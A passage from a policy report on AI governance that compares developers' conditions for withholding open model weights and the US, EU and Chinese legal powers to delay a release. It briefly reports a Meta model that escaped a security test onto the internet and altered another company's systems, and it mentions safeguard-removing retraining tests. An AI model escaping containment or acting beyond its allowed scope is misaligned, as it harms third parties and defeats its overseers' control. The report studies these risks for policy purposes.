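Meta based its levels on what an attacker could accomplish, while DeepSeek uses what other models can already do as its starting point. DeepSeek's starting point is easier for outsiders to check, because they can run the same public tests on two sets of published weights. Meta's standard is less likely to loosen over time, because a rival's reckless release does not by itself make a new model look safe.

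OpenAI's rules for open weights depend partly on the precedent set by gpt-oss. Under its framework, as revised in April 2025, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A strict reading would nearly forbid open release at that level, because downloaders can remove most safeguards. OpenAI therefore tested whether a retrained copy of gpt-oss reached High in a worst-case study, and an internal safety advisory group reviewed the evidence.

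OpenAI's retraining test is the strongest in any of these commitments, and the company published the results in detail. But the gpt-oss study describes only how OpenAI made one decision. If the company skipped the retraining before its next open release, critics could cite the precedent but might struggle to show that it had broken a promise.

Amazon and Nvidia, which both publish open weights, also have general safety frameworks. In February 2025, Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. This promise is easy to apply to a hosted model, but how it applies to open weights depends largely on whether Amazon considers a safeguard appropriate when any skilled downloader can remove it.

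### Reducing an ability instead of waiting

Some Chinese developers have responded to fears about hacking by making their open models less capable of it. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) environments, while keeping general coding skills.

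On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of hacking ability in Moonshot's open models but did not reverse it.

Tencent followed on November 4 with Hy4. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing, and limited the cybersecurity training to defensive content. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) adds that Tencent's own tests found no sign of increased hacking risk, and that the company planned to publish the weights at a later, unannounced date, together with a report on its safety tests.

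Guancha reports that Alibaba has also announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of its advanced models, but Guancha does not specify the method or the models. There is no comparable public measurement of their effect.

A delay withholds the full model from the public for a closed period, during which selected defenders can use it and get a head start. A reduction lets people download the model at once, but attackers and defenders both get a weaker version, and defenders get no head start unless the developer also offers them an unfiltered one.

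A developer can decide to delay a release after seeing the test results, but it has to filter the training data months before it knows how capable the model will be. DeepSeek's option of removing a dangerous ability after a bad result is probably less reliable than filtering, because patched models are less resistant to malicious fine-tuning.

Commey's assumptions make it possible to compare the two approaches. Suppose a reduction makes the published model less useful to attackers by a share r until they find a full substitute, which they do at a rate λ. If ρ is the discount rate, the reduction costs them r/(λ + ρ) discounted years of full capability. A delay of length τ costs them (1 − e^(−(λ + ρ)τ))/(λ + ρ). The costs are equal when:

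τ = −ln(1 − r) / (λ + ρ)

At the baseline rates for sophisticated attackers, a 10% reduction is equivalent to a 30-day delay, and a 50% reduction to a 195-day delay. For defenders, who take longer to find a substitute, the same 10% reduction is equivalent to a 37-day delay.

Estimating r is the hard part, because the same test result can support very different conclusions about how much protection the filtering provides. Moonshot's score fell by about a tenth, which would correspond to a delay of 31 days if usefulness fell in proportion. But the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed ten successes in a row, each independent and with a probability equal to the score, its chance of success would fall from 37% to 12%, equivalent to a delay of about ten months.

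Both figures hold only if nobody restores the missing ability. A skilled team could collect hacking data, fine-tune the model on it, and share the altered version. A developer that relies on a model's reduced ability should therefore measure how much training would restore it, just as it would test the model's refusals.

Defenders also need some of the knowledge that Tencent removed. Security teams use reverse engineering to understand malicious software and penetration testing to find weaknesses in their own systems. InternetUA reports that Tencent trained Hy4 to find and help fix vulnerabilities, so the company tried to preserve defensive uses. Defensive and offensive uses cannot be separated completely, because many attacks also start with finding a vulnerability.

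### The commitments compared

The table uses DeepSeek's December text, even though the company has taken it down, and Meta's February 2025 framework, which had the most explicit consequences.

| Element | DeepSeek | Meta (2025) | OpenAI | Moonshot | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Comparison with the best open and closed models in four areas | Help toward a catastrophe in two areas | "High" capability, including after hostile retraining for gpt-oss | The "absolute frontier" of cyber ability, without a definition | None stated |
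| Test | No service-level guardrails; no fixed scores | Threat scenarios and evaluations; no fixed scores | Worst-case retraining for gpt-oss | Internal cyber test | Internal cyber and biology tests |
| Decision-maker | Ethics committee for L2 and L3 | Company leadership | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group | None stated | None stated |
| Consequence | No open release at L3 without a recorded margin | No release at "high"; development stops at "critical" | Sufficient safeguards before deployment | An aim not to release | No promise to withhold |
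| Way back | Another version or removal of the ability; no date for ending a pause | Mitigations that reduce the risk to "moderate" | Sufficient safeguards | Reduced ability | None stated |
| Publication | Summary and reasons in the model card; margin stays internal | General information in model cards and papers | Detailed study of gpt-oss | Scores with and without the reduction | Test report promised with the weights |
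| Changes | Committee reviews major revisions; no explanation for the removal | Meta could revise the text, and has replaced it | OpenAI must announce it if it relaxes protections after a rival's release | None stated | None stated |

DeepSeek has the most complete trigger for open weights, Meta set the clearest consequences, and OpenAI ran the most demanding test. A developer could combine these existing elements. But none of the five promises a minimum waiting time, so even a model that meets a trigger might be delayed by only a few days.

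Moonshot and Tencent have published measures and intentions, but no condition that would clearly stop a release. Alibaba appears to have published no conditions either.

Moonshot's aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" comes closest. If the frontier includes closed models, that aim would still permit large increases in the cyber capability attackers can download. On ExploitBench in August, an open model scoring 75% would not have extended the frontier, because the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. But it would have beaten GLM-5.3, the best open model in that comparison, by more than 20 points. DeepSeek's rules would have required a red-line analysis for the same model.

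### Criticism and reply

An obvious criticism is that developers assess themselves. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some of these people have good reasons to want a popular release. The policy requires evaluation teams to be independent of release teams. The committee can also invite outside experts when it thinks this necessary, but neither rule lets an outsider stop a release.

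The L3 safety margin is particularly hard to check. Suppose the red line is a 36% success rate for novices planning a biological attack, and DeepSeek estimates that its model would let 30% of them succeed. The margin would appear to be six points, but if the estimate could be off by eight, the true rate might be 38%, above the red line. DeepSeek has not set a minimum margin or committed to publishing its full analyses, so outsiders might never learn that the uncertainty was larger than the margin.

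刘 doubts more generally that companies will enforce their own commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The conflict is sharpest for the strongest models, because a company is likely to reach L3 just when it has its best chance to attract customers. Withholding the weights then may give a rival time to catch up. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have been tested in this situation.

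Supporters can reply that even a weak public text lets people compare a developer's conduct with its promises. DeepSeek's document was deleted, but others had saved copies. In the summary, the company promised that each model card would confirm that it had completed the evaluation, list the risk areas, summarize the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain the decision to publish. If the next flagship model arrives without this information, journalists and customers can ask whether DeepSeek has changed its rules or ignored them. They cannot ask this of Alibaba, which has no comparable public text.

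Companies sometimes accept burdensome restraints that no law requires. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November until January to improve its safeguards. Neither decision concerned open weights, and outsiders cannot easily judge how much each company gave up. Still, these decisions are a reason not to dismiss every voluntary rule as publicity.

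Developers also need to be able to revise early rules. A trigger tied to the hacking tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss in 2025 might have made little sense by April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how quickly hacking ability could grow. Revisions can strengthen a commitment as well as weaken it. Meta, for example, made its trigger easier to meet by changing the requirement from a unique contribution to a substantial one.

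However, a developer can be open about its rules and still change them. It could keep every old version online, explain each change, and apply looser rules only to models whose training had not yet begun. It could also give an outside evaluator the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin and publish a version without the dangerous details. The developer would still make the decision, but it could no longer relax a condition unnoticed just as that condition became burdensome.

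## Legal powers to require a delay in the United States and Europe

Developers can change the conditions they set for withholding weights, but governments could make a delay binding. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Both have other powers that could delay a release, and in June 2026 the US government used one of them against two of Anthropic's hosted models.

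### Four duties that people confuse

News reports often describe any rule that applies before a release as "approval" or "vetting", but there are four separate duties:

- *Publishing a safety framework:* the developer tells the public how it tests its models and handles risks. California requires this of large developers.
- *Notifying:* the developer tells a regulator about a model. The EU requires this for the most powerful models.
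- *Giving early access:* the developer lets the government test a model before other people get it. The United States has a voluntary system for this.
- *Waiting for permission:* the developer may not release the model until a regulator approves. A bill in the US Senate would require this.

Of the four duties, only the duty to wait for permission mandates a delay, because a developer can fulfil the other three and still publish on its planned date.

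Early access can delay a release, depending on which version of the model the government tests. Suppose a developer will finish a model on March 1 and the government wants 30 days with it. The developer can publish on March 1 if the government accepts a near-final version on January 30, but not until March 31 if the government insists on the finished weights. Early access also delays a release if developers fear what the government will do to a company that publishes without its approval.

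### The June 2026 executive order

The main US measure is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and they can work with the government to choose those partners.

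The 30 days therefore come before the trusted partners get the model, and the public may wait longer because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. The order also covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

The government's 30-day period was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. At Commey's baseline rates, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance that defenders finish fixing vulnerable systems before attackers find a substitute, from 42% to 18%. The 30 days would help that much only if government agencies spent them fixing those systems.

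Section 3(c) of the order bars using the framework to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. Formally, a developer can ignore the framework without penalty. But an analysis in Lawfare describes an early concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, and that seems to have happened within weeks.

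On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The restriction on this hosted model lasted about 12 days, and no law required it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen the government use export controls against Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statement confirms that the government requested the limited launch.

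### Whether the framework reaches open weights

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework officials wrote under it reportedly does. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies. Because the administration has kept the framework secret, outsiders cannot check the exemption's terms, and officials could change them without telling the public.

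In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press), MacCarthy (2026) argues against the reported exemption for models with open weights. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. A testing company's mistake let it reach the internet during a security test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which could then skip the review even though Meta would be unable to withdraw it later.

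MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models, but he wants mandatory reviews and a ban on any model that fails. Some opponents think a review would be pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. He replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, but this is a fairly weak reply because a host can notice such attempts and stop them. A better reply is that reviewers can test a copy with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base their decision on the results.

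Opponents also think a ban would be impossible to enforce. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a few websites and run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach the companies that provide these services, though he concedes that it cannot easily reach foreign ones. A mandated delay would be easier to enforce than a ban on weights already in circulation, at least for an American developer, because the government would only have to stop one company from publishing. If a foreign developer ignored the delay, a US review might not begin until the weights were already public.

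The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29 it announced a second executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In November, the White House refused to hand over key documents about the framework despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

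PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the government's testing center, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the government gained the power to delay releases, developers would want to know whether testers or political staff were making the decision.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A Lawfare article describes the license requirement as the first US export control on an AI model, rather than on the chips used to train one. The government lifted the controls almost three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to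 more safeguards, as Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*.

The government could act this quickly because Commerce can privately send a single company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was nevertheless doubtful. A license is required only if something leaves the country or a company "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner. Users of a hosted model send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

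Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. At least one company has challenged the June letter in court.

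These doubts are much smaller for the weights themselves. Giving someone a model's weights transfers the technology, which is probably a release according to the essay. Export law is therefore better suited to controlling private transfers of weights than chatbot access.

### Why published weights are hard to reach

Publishing a model's weights takes them outside US export controls, because under section 734.7 the export regulations generally do not cover technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. The Biden administration kept this exception in January 2025 when it created a specific control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes a clause that excluded any model that "has been 'published'", and King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* also describes open-weight models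 as outside the control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

As written, the rule could have stopped a company from sending its model weights to a foreign customer, but the company could have avoided the rule by releasing the weights publicly.

The US government could write a narrower exception that requires a license before anyone publishes the weights of highly capable models. The delay would last as long as the license application took to process. US export rules have had a similar clause since 2020 for certain computer files for making guns, which remain covered even after someone posts them online. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if the government applies them at the right points. To delay a release, the government would have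 to apply them before the first upload.

A Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. This objection is strong against a permanent control but weaker against a 30-day one, which would allow open access once it ended.

An American license requirement also does little to delay a foreign developer that publishes from its own country. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. But AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it was a poor substitute for the models Anthropic had switched off.

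### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that stops someone from publishing. If a model's weights count as speech, an order to delay publishing them, even briefly, could be a prior restraint.

Some lawyers and civil liberties groups think model weights count as protected speech. They compare weights to source code, which several US courts have treated as expression. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program. An appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision so the case could be reheard, and the question was never finally resolved. One Lawfare article goes further and argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human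 expression. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and use the least restrictive means.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that people use source code to express ideas, whereas weights are mainly instructions to a machine. A programmer can learn Bernstein's method by reading his code, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a model's answers are not messages from its developer, because a chatbot can output opinions that nobody at the company holds, but it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's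 algorithms but not its weights.

The reply seems stronger for a rule based on what a model can do, such as break into a network, than for one based on what it writes. An official who could delay a model because of the political opinions in its output would count as a censor under almost any theory.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Within a short, fixed time, a censor had to either approve the film or go to court, where the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected.

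The government could have 30 days to review model weights, after which the developer could publish them unless a judge had agreed to extend the wait. This would be much easier to defend than an open-ended delay. But an agency that missed the deadline could let a dangerous model out, so the government would have to prepare its court case while the tests were still running.

American courts have occasionally delayed the publication of dangerous technical information. In March 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. No higher court ruled on the order, so it is a weak precedent, but it shows that a court-ordered delay, like a voluntary one, can end when similar material becomes available elsewhere.

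### The 2024 decision to monitor

The US government considered mandatory delays two years before the executive order. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, compared restricting open weights, monitoring their risks, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists a mandatory staged release as one possible restriction. One commenter, Anthony Barrett, proposed that developers start with controlled access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over "a sufficient time period".

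NTIA recognized that restrictions could make biological weapons harder to develop. But it warned that restrictions could also slow safety research and drive talent abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing open models. It chose monitoring, which would give the government time to hire experts and develop tests. That was a reasonable response to the models of 2024, but it came almost two years before Claude Mythos Preview.

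### What Congress might require

Three bills before Congress would go much further than the executive order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before every release of an advanced model.

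The difference between a power to block and a duty to wait is especially important for open weights. A regulator can block a hosted model a week after launch and still prevent most of the harm, but blocking a model a week after its weights are published is too late. A law that relies on blocking must therefore also require developers to give notice and wait long enough for the regulator to test the model.

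Some other proposed powers would also be hard to use once a model's weights are public. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That might work for a model on its developer's servers, but there is no single way to shut down weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would override state AI laws.

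*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan for a mandatory government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. An open-weight developer would therefore face a delay with a maximum length. Khan points out that the delay's value would depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish in time. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but of these two powers only blocking would be useful for open weights.

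### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a report on each new model before or when it releases the model, including by publishing the weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. They can do all of this on release day, so the law creates no waiting period. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the two open models compared with the EU threshold earlier, were both trained with less computation than California's threshold.

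California's SB 53 could make a voluntary delay binding. A large developer has to follow its own published framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. If a developer promised in its framework to keep certain weights private for 60 days, publishing them on day 20 could break the law. The developer could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. This gives companies a legal reason to keep their promises, though it may also encourage them to word those promises vaguely.

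New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiators rewrote the bill to follow California's approach.

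Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An audit could reveal that a developer skipped its own review, but perhaps only months after the developer published the weights. None of the three states requires a developer to wait for approval.

### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble says this notice is especially important for planned open releases, because compliance problems are harder to fix after release. The developer must also test the model,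 including against deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks.

A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source license can skip some of the technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

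The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code recommends core safety measures before release for both open and closed models. Because developers can't easily monitor published weights, the Code emphasizes safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta declined to sign it.

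Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also prepare a report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept an interim version and receive the full one up to 15 working days later. Regulators might therefore get the full report on an open model three weeks after its weights became public. Signatories do not have to wait for a reply to either version before releasing the model.

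### Whether the EU can stop or postpone a release

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. If it is worried about a model, it can demand documents and then evaluate the model itself. It can also hold formal talks with the developer and make any resulting safety promises binding. It can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

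These powers could produce a delay, but the Act sets no standard waiting period and doesn't require approval in advance. They would probably work best when a developer first offers a model in Europe through an API, because the Commission could then evaluate it and try to restrict the planned publication of its weights. With a closed period of two weeks, like Z.AI's, the Commission would have to act extremely quickly. It is less clear whether it could restrict a model that had never been on the market, because the Act refers to restricting or withdrawing a model's availability.

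The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, including for free. A company could try to avoid it by excluding Europeans from its license, as Meta did for the multimodal Llama 4 models. Such a clause would keep law-abiding businesses away, but an attacker would still download the weights. A fine is also hard to collect from a foreign company with no office or assets in Europe.

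| Instrument | Can it impose waiting? | Maximum time | Reach over foreign developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No, but it can work as a delay in practice | 30 days before trusted partners get access; no limit on later stages | Unclear, because the framework is secret | None in the order |
| US export controls | Yes, for transfers of unpublished weights; a delay to publication would probably need a new rule | None | Weak for models developed and published abroad | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for willful violations |
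| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes, until approval | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No, though California can enforce a developer's own promise to wait | None | Possible in law, hard to enforce | Up to $1 million per violation in California and for a first violation in New York |
| EU AI Act | No automatic wait, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
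| EU Code of Practice | Only through the developer's own risk decision | None | Signatories only | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |

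## How China might restrict or delay open releases

American and European regulators can do little to delay a model that a Chinese company publishes from China, and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., December 2025) listed the 25 open models that scored highest on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Chinese developers had made 23 of them. A year later, the best open model is still Chinese. If China had held back every model stronger than Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, the open-weight lag in early December 2026 could have almost doubled.

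China has no general rule that makes developers wait before publishing weights. But since October 2026 they have had to register some releases with the government first, and officials and scholars have discussed further restrictions.

### What the rules on AI services leave out

China regulates public chatbots much more strictly than downloadable models. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with regulators. The company is also responsible for keeping illegal content out of the model's answers.

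A developer that only uploads weights to a site like Hugging Face isn't offering such a service. If another company uses the weights to build a public chatbot in China, that company takes on the duties. The duties don't apply to a company that builds one in Brazil or to someone who runs the model privately.

The government could still stop a release without a specific law. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that the government has the means to do so, "legal or other". He concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

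### The October export rules

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which contains a rule and a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The public could comment on the draft until November 15, and the draft restrictions take effect only when the ministries issue a final version.

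The rule took effect immediately. Before a company transfers a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there, it must register the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

So far, registration seems to have caused little delay. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released technology openly and licensed it abroad, so both companies had finished within six days. Moonshot's closed period also changed little, from 11 days for Kimi K3 before the rule to 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro after it.

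The draft classifies a large model as restricted if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The restricted category therefore includes most of the Chinese models that anyone would want to delay for safety reasons.

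The draft export controls would hardly slow open releases. The Ministry of Commerce told reporters that companies would get automatic licenses to open-source AI technology and could export it almost as soon as they reported it. The controls would not cover weights that are already public. Foreigners could still use restricted models through an API or app, although installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

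Some technologies would be banned from export altogether, including AI models of any size trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security, and technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would be restricted but not banned.

It is unclear how officials would apply the malicious-code ban to a general model such as GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks but also does ordinary programming. If they applied the ban to such a model, its developer presumably couldn't publish the weights at all. If they applied it only to specialized attack tools, it would have almost no effect on open releases.

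The withdrawn American rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights, but it let a developer publish without telling anyone. A Chinese developer must first get an automatic license from the ministry. If the ministry instead required an ordinary review for the strongest models, China would have a mandatory pre-release review.

### Proposals for stricter limits

Two Chinese scholars have proposed stronger controls, which Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier system in May at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court:

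- *Basic and general-purpose technology:* the developer files information with regulators and can then release it.
- *Strategic and frontier technology:* the developer must pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
- *Core technology that affects national security:* the developer generally may not release it openly, or may do so only within a strictly controlled group.

The middle tier would amount to a pre-release review, and the top tier would amount to withholding a model with no set end date. Chen's proposal, as Cheung and Wang describe it, does not specify how long an assessment could take.

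Huang Li proposes that the government list models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would cover any model that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second condition is far too broad if officials read it literally. GLM models had already helped find more than 2,400 suspected flaws by August, so Huang's rule could ban most good open coding models, including those that defenders use. A workable version would need a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a whole attack without help.

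The Ministry of Commerce has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to Chinese companies' best AI models, including unreleased ones. In July, The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the ministry had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) about such limits. ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) said the talks covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed making it a national security offense to leak or steal AI technology. The reports rely on unnamed sources, who said the limits might apply only to future models or never take effect.

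The October draft was much milder than those reports suggested, because it does not restrict hosted access and makes open release easy. Companies may have helped soften it. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials consulted leading developers beforehand, and two lawyers who took part said the draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

| Measure | Status | Effect on publishing weights | Length of wait |
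|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 measures on AI services | Rule in force | None unless someone offers a public service in mainland China | None |
| Registration before export | Rule in force since October 16, 2026 | Developer registers listed technology first | None stated |
| Export list | Official draft | Automatic license if restricted; no export if prohibited | Almost none, or indefinite |
| Ministry's meetings with companies | Reported official signal | Possible limits on foreign access | Undecided |
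| Chen's three tiers | Scholar's proposal | Filing, assessment, or little or no open release | None stated |
| Huang's list | Scholar's proposal | Ban for listed models | Indefinite |

### Why Beijing has favored openness

China's shortage of computing power is probably the most practical reason for Chinese companies to release their models openly. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, foreign customers can run the model on their own machines, and outside developers improve it for free. A popular hosted model can quickly exhaust a company's capacity. Moonshot, for example, had to stop taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 within days.

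Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. When a leading model's weights are public, any Chinese chipmaker can adapt its hardware and software to that model, which makes its chips more useful and their buyers less dependent on Nvidia's software.

The Chinese government also wants influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. Delaying open releases for long would make Chinese models less attractive to other countries, particularly if an American company openly released a comparable model in the meantime.

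The fourth reason is independence. Chinese ministries, banks and military units can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign provider can cut them off. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had integrated DeepSeek models into their systems, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. But independence is a weak argument for publishing weights worldwide, because a developer could give the weights to Chinese institutions privately.

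Chinese companies also have their own reasons to release models openly. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, said that American customers "just don't accept your API" if it comes from a Chinese company, so Z.AI had to be open to enter that market. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed to earn money from hosting them.

### What could change Beijing's mind

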